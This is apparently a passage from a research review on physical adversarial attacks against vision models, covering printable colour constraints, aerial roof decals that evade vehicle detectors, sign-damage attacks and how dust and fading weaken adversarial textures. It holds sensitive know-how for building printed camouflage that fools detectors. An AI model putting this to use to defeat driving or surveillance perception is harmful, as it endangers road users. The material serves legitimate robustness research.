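SwitchPatch, the printed patch that a coloured lamp activates, has a similar weakness. Jiang and colleagues tested it outdoors at three times of day, counting a success only if the detector read the stop sign correctly without the lamp, missed it under one colour and misread it under another. The success rate was 0.1% at around 2 pm, 48.7% at around 5 pm and 3.6% at around 8 pm. The night rate was low mainly because the detector read the sign correctly without the lamp only 7% of the time.

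The afternoon failure came from sunlight washing out the torch's colour. If all of the torch's rated 3,000 lumens had reached the half-metre-square patch, the patch would have received 12,000 lux, and the coloured filter blocked some of that. Direct sun can supply several times as much white light. Like the screen result, this one concerns sunlight overpowering an attacker's own light, and it doesn't measure glare on a print.

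### Later tests of printed patches

No published test since 2020 appears to have isolated the effect of glare on a printed attack, for either current or older detectors. One may still exist, since such a measurement could easily be part of a paper on another subject. *AdvScene* (2026) describes the evaluation of physical attacks in general as still limited.

Recent physical tests mostly vary other conditions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) compares patches on cut-out figures at different distances and viewing angles. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers drove towards a person holding a patch printed on A4 paper and filmed from inside the car with a phone. The detector found the person reliably with blank paper and failed completely with the patch. This shows a printed patch can work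 when filmed from a moving car, but the researchers note they couldn't strictly control the surroundings, and they didn't compare results with and without glare.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* comes closer to testing sun glare, with five light levels. It used 30 types of patches and 540 frames shot on an iPhone 16 Pro at distances of 3 to 9 metres. But if a patch is less effective in strong light, the cause could be either overexposure or reflections, as in the R-PGA test on model cars.

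A glare test would have to keep the exposure and the total light constant while moving the lamp into and out of the mirror direction. It should also use several cameras, because a camera's processing affects the result. Woo and Lee cite a study by Wei and co-authors that found that differences between cameras can strongly affect how reliably a patch works.

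## A decal limited to the colours one printer can produce

An optimiser can choose any colour that a screen can show, but a printer can't reproduce all of them, as happened with GRAPHITE's blue. A printer makes colours with inks that absorb part of the light reflected by a white sheet. It makes blue by overlapping cyan and magenta, but in practice both inks also absorb some blue light, so the printed blue is darker and greyer than the one on the screen.

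### The non-printability score

Researchers usually deal with this by adding a penalty, the non-printability score, to the detector loss. Sharif and co-authors introduced it in 2016 for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) traces the idea to colour management, the technology that translates colours between devices. For a pixel with colour $\hat p$, the original score is

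$$\mathrm{NPS}(\hat p) = \prod_{c\in P} \lVert \hat p - c\rVert$$

where $P$ is a list of printable colours and the bars give the distance between two colours in RGB. If the pixel matches any colour on the list, one factor is zero and so is the product. A version now common keeps only the distance to the nearest printable colour:

$$\mathrm{NPS}_{\text{nearest}}(\hat p) = \min_{c\in P} \lVert \hat p - c\rVert$$

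Adding up the scores of all pixels gives the penalty for the texture.

Suppose a pixel is a strong blue (RGB 0.10, 0.30, 0.90). The list of printable colours contains a duller blue (0.15, 0.25, 0.65), a red (0.75, 0.15, 0.15) and a near-white (0.95, 0.95, 0.95), at distances of 0.26, 1.00 and 1.07. The original score, which is the product of these distances, is 0.28, and the nearest-colour score is 0.26. The two scores differ much more when the list is long. With 30 colours at a typical distance of 0.6, the product shrinks to about 0.0000002, so almost every pixel looks printable, whereas the nearest-colour score doesn't shrink this way.

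Either version only discourages unprintable colours. The optimiser can keep an unprintable colour if it weakens the detector enough to outweigh the penalty, so the result depends on the penalty's weight. *DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the score to its loss for patches printed on T-shirts. Woo and Lee use the score for their aerial patches with a fixed weight of 0.01 and do not test other values.

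The score also depends on the list of printable colours. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sharif and co-authors printed a palette containing a fifth of the RGB colour space, photographed it and treated the photographed values as printable. Their list was therefore specific to their printer and camera. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, point out that researchers typically use a generic list instead. (They say this of the original score too, which doesn't fit the 2019 account.) With a generic list, the score can allow a colour that the printer at hand can't reproduce, or penalise one that it can.

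### Measuring how wrong a colour looks

RGB distance is a poor guide to visible differences. Changing the red value of a pure screen green (0, 1, 0) from 0 to 0.2 gives an RGB distance of 0.2, but few people would notice. Raising a dark grey from 0.10 to about 0.22 in all three channels gives the same distance, and the change is obvious. CIEDE2000, a colour-difference formula that Luo, Cui and Rigg published in 2001, gives about 0.8 for the green and 9 for the grey, on a scale where a difference of 1 is barely visible.

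The formula compares two colours by lightness $L$, chroma $C$ (how far a colour is from grey) and hue $H$:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\right)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}}$$

The weights $S$ depend on the colours being compared. For instance, $S_C$ grows with chroma, so the same difference in chroma counts for less between two vivid colours than between two greyish ones. $R_T$ is a correction for blues.

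CIEDE2000 can show how closely a print resembles the design to a human eye, but it doesn't predict the detector's response.

### A chart of 216 colours

Shrestha and colleagues design decals for the roofs of vehicles seen from the air. They printed a chart of 216 colours evenly spaced in RGB, scanned it, and used markers in its corners to straighten the scan. The median CIEDE2000 difference between the requested and printed colours was 14.4, and one colour in twenty differed by more than about 25. Average chroma, or vividness, fell by about 46% in print, from 60.1 to 32.7.

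The scan shows the colours under the scanner's lamp, and they may look different in daylight. A flatbed scanner also largely avoids the mirror-like reflections that would make dark, vivid colours on a glossy sheet look greyer outdoors.

Shrestha and colleagues reduced the chart to eight representative colours, which they call "inks" although each is a mixture of the printer's real inks. The optimiser could use only these eight and the colours of a reference design, a plain cargo marking, so it worked with a small sample of the printer's gamut.

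### From simulated print to aerial image

The images come from AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars that runs on Unreal Engine. The program pastes a decal two metres square onto the roof in a finished frame. The decal is 256 by 256 pixels, and each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so about seven decal pixels fit across one image pixel. The program blurs away detail that the camera could not record from that height.

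To keep the colours printable, the optimiser uses a "soft" nearest-colour penalty, with colour distances measured by CIEDE2000. If a pixel is at distances of 5.0 and 5.2 from two inks, 69% of the pull on it is towards the first and 31% towards the second, so it can still switch. An ordinary nearest-colour penalty would pull it towards only the first. A separate step then snaps the colours to the palette so that only printable ones remain.

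At every optimisation step, a simulated print chain also draws random values for the sheet's reflectance, its specular reflection and the light. Few of the pipelines described so far vary specular reflection during optimisation. But the decal is added to a finished frame, so a shadow on the roof would stop at the decal's edge, as in other composites.

Shrestha and colleagues optimised the decals against RetinaNet, a detector that draws boxes around objects, and SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model that gives every pixel a class such as "vehicle" or "road". They tested the decals on these two models and nine others, using 2,534 views of a box truck and two pickups that were not used in the optimisation. An attack on a segmentation model succeeds if the predicted vehicle region overlaps the true one by at least half without the decal but by less than half with it.

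Any object on a roof can cause errors, so they pasted the unoptimised cargo marking at the same size in the same places as a control. Net success is the decal's success rate minus the control's:

$$\text{net} = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{decal}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

On the detector FCOS, one decal had a success rate of 0.053 and the control 0.049, so the optimised pattern added only 0.004.

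### Printable colours against an unrestricted palette

The main comparison is between decals limited to the measured colours and decals that used a uniform "colour cube", a palette that ignores the printer's limits. The other seventeen recorded settings were the same for both. Shrestha and colleagues optimised each kind of decal three times from different random starts. The table gives average success rates, and its last column shows whether all three runs with one palette beat all three with the other.

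| Model | Control | Colour cube | Measured colours | Difference | Clear separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.173 | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.001 | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | No |
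| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 0.326 | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 0.370 | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | Yes |
| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | No |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | Marginal |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | Yes |

The first six are closed-set segmentation models, which are limited to a fixed list of classes. The measured colours worked better on three of them. The colour cube was clearly stronger on CLIPSeg, an open-vocabulary model that segments whatever a text prompt describes. The cube was also stronger on two of the four detectors, although no decal had a net success above 0.026 on any detector.

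With three runs per palette, chance alone would separate the two groups about one time in ten, but seven clear separations among twelve rows are hard to attribute to chance. The differences vary greatly in size. On SegFormer-B2, the difference of 0.005 is about eleven of some 2,200 images. DeepLabv3-R101 has the largest gain, but it detected the vehicle in only 27% of the images without a decal, so its rates cover a small part of the test set.

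Both palettes use the same cargo marking as a control, so the control corrects for an object on the roof but not for the colours themselves. Testing an unoptimised pattern in each palette would show the effect of the colours alone.

In simulation, the colour-cube decal also kept colours that the printer couldn't reproduce. Its colours had a median distance of 8.0 from the nearest printable colour, compared with zero for the other decal. A printed colour-cube decal would look different and might not work as well, so the comparison probably overstates its effectiveness.

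### Hue matters more than vividness

The obvious explanation for the gains was that printable palettes are duller and smaller, which might lead the optimiser to favour broad shapes that remain visible from a distance. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with eleven more decals against SegFormer-B0, one using the measured colours again and ten using altered palettes.

| What they varied | Palettes | Success rates |
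|---|---|---|
| Chroma, with eight colours | Half, measured, 1.5 times, double | 0.103, 0.151, 0.146, 0.142 |
| Number of colours, at similar chroma | 3, 5, 8 (measured), 16, 32 | 0.110, 0.119, 0.151, 0.107, 0.126 |
| Hues only | Three random sets of eight | 0.035, 0.113, 0.136 |

Repeated runs with the same palette typically differ by about 0.018, so doubling the chroma made no clear difference, although it made the palette more vivid than the colour cube. There was no trend with the number of colours either. Results varied most, from 0.035 to 0.136, among palettes with different hues but the same number of colours and the same intended lightness and chroma. Converting these palettes to RGB changed their chroma slightly, but this can't explain the ranking, because the most successful palette had the lowest chroma.

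Each palette was run only once, so only the very weak random set and the half-chroma palette differ clearly from the measured one. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the particular colours matter, but do not explain why the printer's colours suited some models.

A study of camouflage clothing also found that a pattern's effectiveness depends on its colours. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), the optimiser could only move 256 points, each of which gave the area closest to it a fixed colour from a camouflage palette. Digitally dressing people in the patterns lowered the person detector's average precision from 0.70 to 0.26 for one palette, and by 0.32 to 0.36 for the other four. The comparison patterns used the same palettes without optimisation, so the falls came from the arrangement of the shapes.

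Repainting a finished pattern in another palette removed almost all of this effect. Changing a single colour did much less, and the largest loss described was about 0.17, when a near-black green became almost lime. Some single-colour changes strengthened the effect, such as shifting a green towards cyan. Printing errors are usually much smaller than a swap of the whole palette, and the tests were digital, so they don't show how much a real misprint would weaken the effect. The results still support choosing printable colours before optimisation instead of correcting them afterwards.

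### Why a smaller gamut need not weaken an attack

Researchers commonly assume that fewer available colours mean a weaker attack, and Feng and colleagues found that a printability penalty made good attacks harder to find. The assumption is reasonable because adding colours to a palette can't make its best pattern worse on the training images, since the best pattern from the smaller palette is still available.

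This argument doesn't settle the comparison between the measured colours and the cube. Neither palette contains the other, so the measured set can include useful colours that the cube lacks. The optimiser may also miss the best pattern. On UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T, changing the loss and the colour representation raised net success from 0.115 to 0.152 with the same size limits and design constraints. Shrestha and colleagues also tested the decals on new vehicles and mostly on other models, where the pattern that did best in training need not be the strongest.

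Printable decals are still less effective than unconstrained ones. In another experiment, a separate decal was fitted to each of 24 images. With freely chosen pixels, the decals made SegFormer-B0 stop recognising 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. With the palette, smoothing and reference design imposed, the figure was 26%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the limited colours from that of the other constraints.

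### No detected effect in print

Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal with the measured colours and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 24 pairs of photographs under three kinds of light, each pair showing a scene with and without the decal. They calculated the equivalent height of the camera by comparing the model's known length with its length in the photograph.

In 21 pairs the equivalent height was within the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 photographs without the decal and in all 21 with it. When $n$ independent trials bring no success, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

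$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which gives 0.133 for 21 trials. The simulated rate for views from nearly overhead was 0.121, so the test can't exclude it. If the printed decal did succeed at that rate, 21 independent pairs would still bring no success about 7% of the time.

The pairs were not fully independent either, because they came from only seven camera poses. Counting each pose as one trial would raise the upper limit to 0.35. In six of the seven poses, the decal lowered the detector's confidence by about 0.01 or less on average. The one success came from a closer photograph outside the simulated range, where the vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need around a hundred pairs to tell a rate of 0.121 from zero.

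This test does not show whether printable colours work better than unrestricted ones, because it did not include a printed colour-cube decal. It also used a detector, while the measured colours had improved the attack only on segmentation models. Segmentation could not be tested in print because SegFormer-B0 outlined the model vehicles well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs taken without a decal.

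### Earlier prints seen from above

Shrestha and colleagues note that two earlier studies support the same conclusion. In one, a desert test, Hartnett and colleagues found no drone frame in which a patch worked. Colour was probably not the main reason the patches failed. The team had printed patches on office paper, fabric and matt sheets up to 1.2 metres square, and when they photographed two of the prints close up with phones, the detector reported many objects that weren't there, as intended. The printed colours had therefore kept at least part of their effect.

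A phone picture of the Jeep with several patches attached showed no such false detections, which again points to scale or lighting. One patch, 160 pixels wide, was optimised on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres, so it represented a square 48 metres across, but the print was about 40 times smaller. None of the patches were optimised with random changes of angle or brightness.

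The other study, by Woo and Lee, gives weaker support for a null result, because it reprints results in which printed roof patches worked on a side street. In a car park, filmed from about 60 metres, the patches lowered the detector's confidence to between 21% and 75% of normal. Printing evidently doesn't rule out an effect from above, although these patches were on real cars and were much larger than a decal on a die-cast model.

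### Vinyl, paint and the view from a car

The measured palette covers only one printer, one kind of sheet and fresh ink. No published study appears to have measured the gamut of a vinyl-wrap printer or of automotive paint and then optimised a texture within it. Some large-format printers have extra inks, such as orange or green, that extend the gamut, and a laminate can change how dark and vivid the colours look. The 46% loss of chroma therefore may not hold for wraps.

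A body shop mixes each paint colour from its own pigments, so it can produce some vivid colours that a printer has to imitate by overlapping inks. But every extra colour needs another round of masking and spraying, so a few flat colours are more practical than a photographic pattern. The three-colour decal's success rate of 0.110, compared with 0.151 for eight colours, suggests that so few colours can still work, although it comes from a single simulated run. Metallic and pearlescent paints change with the viewing angle, so a single RGB value can't describe them.

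The aerial viewpoint also makes these results hard to apply to driving. On SegFormer-B0, the success rate fell from 0.289 when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, and a camera on another car sees a roof or bonnet at an even flatter angle. Doors and rear panels would need separate tests.

The measurement is easy to repeat for a driving simulator. A researcher could print the chart on the intended vinyl, laminate it and measure the colours, then optimise the texture using only those colours. To test how much of an existing texture's effect would remain after printing, they could replace each colour with its measured printed version before loading the texture into CARLA. Otherwise, the simulator would display colours that the finished wrap will not have.

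## Dirt, fading and damage

Nearly all the prints described so far were new when researchers photographed them. A wrap stays on a car for about three to seven years, according to Cars.com's *How Long Does a Vinyl Wrap Last?*, and the film manufacturer Hexis (2022) says gradual changes in colour and gloss are inevitable. Wraps also collect dirt and scratches. Researchers have measured how dust and sunlight change a surface, and have used simulated damage to mislead classifiers, but there is very little evidence on how wear affects an adversarial texture.

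### Damage chosen to mislead a classifier

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses realistic damage as the attack. Its program, AdvWT, makes a picture of a clean traffic sign look cracked, rusty, peeling or dirty, and searches for damage that causes a classifier to misidentify the sign.

The researchers collected 2,257 photographs of undamaged signs and 2,272 of damaged ones to train StarGAN v2, an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect generated images. The paper describes the photographs as paired at one point, but the training used only the labels "clean" and "damaged" and didn't need before-and-after pictures of the same sign. The generator combines a picture of a sign with a "style code", a list of numbers that describes the damage. One training penalty is for failing to recover the original picture from the altered one, which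 discourages the generator from changing the number on a speed limit sign.

The search for misleading damage works as follows:

1. Draw a random style code $s$ for typical damage, apply it to the clean sign and record the classifier's confidence in the correct answer.
2. Draw 30 new codes from the range $s \pm \alpha|s|$, starting with $\alpha = 0.1$.
3. Generate a damaged sign from each code and run the classifier on it.
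4. Stop if the classifier changes its answer. Otherwise keep the code that lowered its confidence the most, raise $\alpha$ by 0.1 and repeat, up to 1.5.

The program therefore tries at most 450 new versions of the damage per sign. At the largest $\alpha$, a number in the code can grow to two and a half times its value or change from positive to negative, so the result may no longer resemble natural damage. Irshad and colleagues chose the upper limit to reach a success rate of about 98%, not to keep the damage realistic. Still, 32 volunteers rated the pictures' realism at 3.66 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.17 for real signs and 1.66 for signs with simulated shadows.

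They attacked eight classifiers, five convolutional networks and three transformers, using a mixed collection of signs and a set of high-quality photographs of German signs. The table gives the average percentage of signs that the classifiers misclassified.

| Change to the sign | Mixed collection | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Laser beam | 70.0 | 59.7 |
| Shadow | 81.4 | 73.5 |
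| Reflected light | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| AdvWT damage | 91.4 | 93.3 |

(For unaltered signs in the mixed collection, the paper prints an average of 15.2, but its eight individual results average 9.6.)

These are worst cases, because the search fits the damage to one sign and one classifier. Damage designed against one classifier misled the others less often, with rates of 45% to 64% on the mixed collection and 28% to 41% on the German signs, depending on which classifier the search had used. Ordinary damage is much less harmful, and a classifier without special training correctly read 90.1% of photographs of real damaged signs. Adding AdvWT's pictures to its training raised this to 95.4%, compared with 93.4% for standard image corruptions, which suggests that the generated damage partly resembles real damage. Irshad and colleagues report no error rate for generated damage before the search, so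 it is unclear how much the search added.

For a physical test, Irshad and colleagues printed clean and damaged versions of a 50 km/h sign and photographed both with an iPhone 11, indoors and outdoors. In their example photographs, the classifier misreads the damaged sign from several distances and angles, but they give no success rate. The print reproduced only the colours of the damage. On a real sign, rust is rough and matt, while the sheeting around it may still be shiny. A spot that has lost its retroreflective sheeting also looks dark in headlights. They acknowledge that their method doesn't model how a damaged material responds to light.

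The experiments show that realistic damage can cause errors on an ordinary sign. They don't show how damage affects a sign or car that already has an adversarial texture, where it could also destroy the pattern that fools the model.

### Even fading and smearing

The closest evidence on that question comes from Shao (2023). *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* digitally altered finished patches that covered about a tenth of each picture and were meant to make the image classifier ResNet-50 output a label chosen by the attacker. Some patches used the full range of brightness, and others used only part of it to be less conspicuous.

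Shao tried three changes. A colour shift added the same number to every red, green and blue value, a blur mixed each pixel with its immediate neighbours, and random variation changed the values by up to 20% to imitate printing errors. These are the success rates, in per cent, on 1,000 pictures.

| Brightness range of the patch | Unchanged | Colour shift | Blur | Random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
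| Full | 89.4 | 90.8 | 47.8 | 83.3 |
| 0.35 | 89.5 | 87.9 | 22.7 | 67.2 |
| 0.24 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 10.1 | 27.3 |

The colour shift made almost no difference. Shao kept it small enough to avoid clipping, so a patch that already used the full range had little room to shift. The patch limited to 0.24 of the range had much more room, so its result is more convincing, although the paper doesn't give the size of the shift.

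The blur used a kernel of only three by three pixels on a patch 70 pixels wide, yet it roughly halved the success of the full-range patch. A blur this small erases fine detail but leaves large shapes almost intact. With typical kernel weights, it turns a checkerboard of single pixels with values of 0.05 and 0.8 into a uniform 0.425, but it changes two broad areas with those values only along their border.

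Smearing has a similar effect on a print. Grease or a dirty cloth carries colour and grime across the edges of the pattern, and fine scratches scatter light from one colour into the next. Uniform fading resembles the colour shift more closely because every edge stays sharp and in the same place. But fading also brings the colours closer together, whereas Shao's shift kept the differences between pixels the same. The light that returns through a layer of ink falls roughly exponentially with the amount of ink, so if white vinyl returns 16 times as much light as a dark block and the block loses 30% of its ink, the ratio falls to $16^{0.7}$, or about 7.

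The patches with a narrow range were also much less robust to blur and random variation. Fading and dust narrow a pattern's range, so a further smear may spoil a worn texture more easily than a fresh one. This is only a guess, because Shao optimised these patches for a narrow range rather than fading strong ones.

It is also unclear whether these results apply to a camouflage on a car. ResNet-50 doesn't have to locate objects, and many camouflages have broader shapes than these patches because their designers penalise abrupt changes between pixels. In one similar result for a detector, Wu and colleagues' random patterns lost most of their effect when interpolation softened the edges of the blocks.

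### How dust changes reflection

In 2007, Sun, Sunkavalli and colleagues, in *Time-Varying BRDFs*, measured how dust changes the reflection from a surface. A robot arm moved a lamp around each sample while four cameras recorded it from angles of 0 to 75 degrees. They repeated this as they added household dust or joint compound, a fine plaster-like powder, to five painted surfaces and a fabric. Their formula for the dusty surface is

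$$\rho(\tau) = (1-T)\,\rho_{\text{dust}} + T\,\rho_d + e^{-\lambda\tau}\rho_s$$

with

$$T = e^{-\tau\left(\frac{1}{\cos\theta_i}+\frac{1}{\cos\theta_r}\right)}$$

Here $\rho_d$ is the clean surface's diffuse reflection, $\rho_s$ is its specular reflection and $\rho_{\text{dust}}$ is the reflection from the dust. The optical thickness $\tau$ measures how strongly the dust layer blocks light. $T$ is the share of the surface's diffuse light that gets through the layer. It falls as the lamp's angle $\theta_i$ or the camera's angle $\theta_r$ increases, because the light then takes a longer path through the dust.

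Suppose the dust has an albedo of 0.35 and covers 30% of a surface seen and lit face-on, so $T$ is 0.7. For the two blocks used in earlier examples, with albedos of 0.05 and 0.8, the result is

$$0.7\times0.05+0.3\times0.35=0.14 \qquad 0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.35=0.665$$

The ratio falls from 16 to 4.75. If the dust looks equally bright from every direction, moving the camera while keeping the same dust and face-on light gives these values.

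| Surface and camera angle | $T$ | Dark block | Bright block | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, any angle | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 16 |
| Dusty, 0° | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 4.8 |
| Dusty, 60° | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 3.5 |
| Dusty, 75° | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 2.4 |

Most of the change is in the dark block, as with a reflected sky. But the ratio may exaggerate the harm to an attack. Shao's patches still worked after a shift that lowers ratios but preserves differences, and face-on dust lowers the difference between the blocks only from 0.75 to 0.525. The difference falls by about a third in ordinary pixel values, which give more weight to dark tones.

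Dust also dulls highlights. Sun and colleagues found that highlights fade faster than the diffuse colour, with $\lambda$ at about 3.3 for household dust and 11 for joint compound. At the thickness in the face-on example, household dust removes about 45% of the highlight and joint compound 86%. Dust could therefore help a camouflage under strong glare. By the formula, household dust improves the contrast between the two blocks only if glare has cut their ratio to about 2 or less, while joint compound improves it once the ratio is about 4 or less.

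These figures don't apply to a bonnet seen at 84 degrees. The formula's highlight term doesn't depend on the viewing angle, and Sun and colleagues say their equipment may have missed reflections at grazing angles. They also didn't measure vinyl.

Dust settles mainly on level surfaces. Sun and colleagues assumed in their rendered scenes that surfaces collect more dust the more they face upwards, and CARLA's car material uses a similar rule. Dust would then weaken a pattern on a bonnet or roof before one on a door, where road mud is more likely to cover the lower edge.

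### Inks that fade at different rates

Printed vinyl fades unevenly. Vipond's Paints' *Universal Digi Clear Improves Weathering Performance, Colour Fastness & Helps Maintain Gloss* (2011) reports a test of prints from two ink suppliers, with and without the company's clear coating. A laboratory in northern Queensland mounted the samples on a device that follows the sun and intensifies its ultraviolet light. The company estimates that 6 months on the device equals about 2.5 years outdoors, and 12 months equals about 5 years.

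The ratings run from 1 (no change) to 5 (fail), with one number for each supplier.

| Ink | Uncoated, 6 months | Uncoated, 12 months | Coated, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Yellow | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Magenta | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Cyan | 3, 4 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |

A rating of 5 meant "gloss & colour obliterated". The company tested its own product and published no colour or gloss measurements, so the coating's benefit needs independent confirmation. The difference between the inks is easier to believe because the company had no obvious reason to favour black and yellow.

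Uneven fading can remove some of a texture's edges and leave others. A printer makes green from cyan and yellow, and orange from magenta and yellow. If the cyan and magenta fade away, green and orange both turn yellow and the boundary between them disappears. A blue shape on white vinyl would disappear completely, while a black one would stay. FESPA's *How can printers manage the changing outdoor durability of Large Format Print?* also warns that in mixed colours the less durable ink fades first and changes the design. Shao's uniform shift doesn't represent this kind of fading. The camouflage clothing study comes closer, and it found that replacing the whole palette did far more damage than changing one colour.

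Gloss can change without a matching change in colour. Decoral System (2025), an Italian company that tests decorated powder coatings, reports that one sample kept only 63% of its gloss after 1,243 hours of accelerated ageing, with a barely visible colour difference of 1.03. A sample from Decoral System (2020) kept 89% of its gloss after 1,333 hours but changed colour by 3.44. These coatings aren't vinyl, but they show why simulating an old surface requires a measured roughness as well as a faded colour map.

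### Testing a worn camouflage

A search found no test of a dirty, faded or scratched camouflage against a detector, though it was too limited to rule one out. The closest match, *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), studies patches of fluorescent ink that should stay invisible until the attacker triggers them. It tracked the ink's transparency for up to five days, because air and moisture gradually make the ink visible. Its main concern was whether people would notice the patch, and five days is very short compared with the life of a wrap.

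A proper test would start with three sets of vinyl panels, one in a plain colour, one with a random pattern and one with the adversarial texture. Both patterns would be printed in the same colours. The researcher would laminate the panels like a real wrap, measure their colour and gloss, and photograph them on a car from fixed positions in fixed light. The panels would then be divided into four groups. One would go into a weathering chamber, one would get measured amounts of dust, one would be scratched or smeared, and one would stay in the dark as a control.

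*Imaging materials* (2011), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes standard ways to age prints outdoors and in the laboratory, including prints on vinyl. It would be wise to age some panels outdoors as well as in the laboratory, because a short exposure to intense light can have a different effect from a long exposure to weak light, even if the total amount of light is the same (ISO, *Imaging materials*, 2018). Vipond's conversion from months to years is uncertain for the same reason.

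After ageing, the researcher would repeat the photographs and compare how much better the adversarial texture works than the random pattern:

$$\text{change} = \big(S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{adversarial}}\big)_{\text{worn}} - \big(S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{adversarial}}\big)_{\text{new}}$$

$S$ is the detector's AP@0.5, so a negative result means wear has weakened the adversarial pattern. Washing the dusty panels and photographing them again would show whether the weakening was temporary.

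A simulated version would be much cheaper and could come first. Researchers can apply the dust formula to the published ACTIVE and RAUCA textures before loading them into CARLA. They can also simulate the loss of individual inks if they know how the printer mixes each colour. The printed panels would then show whether the simulation had predicted the right loss.
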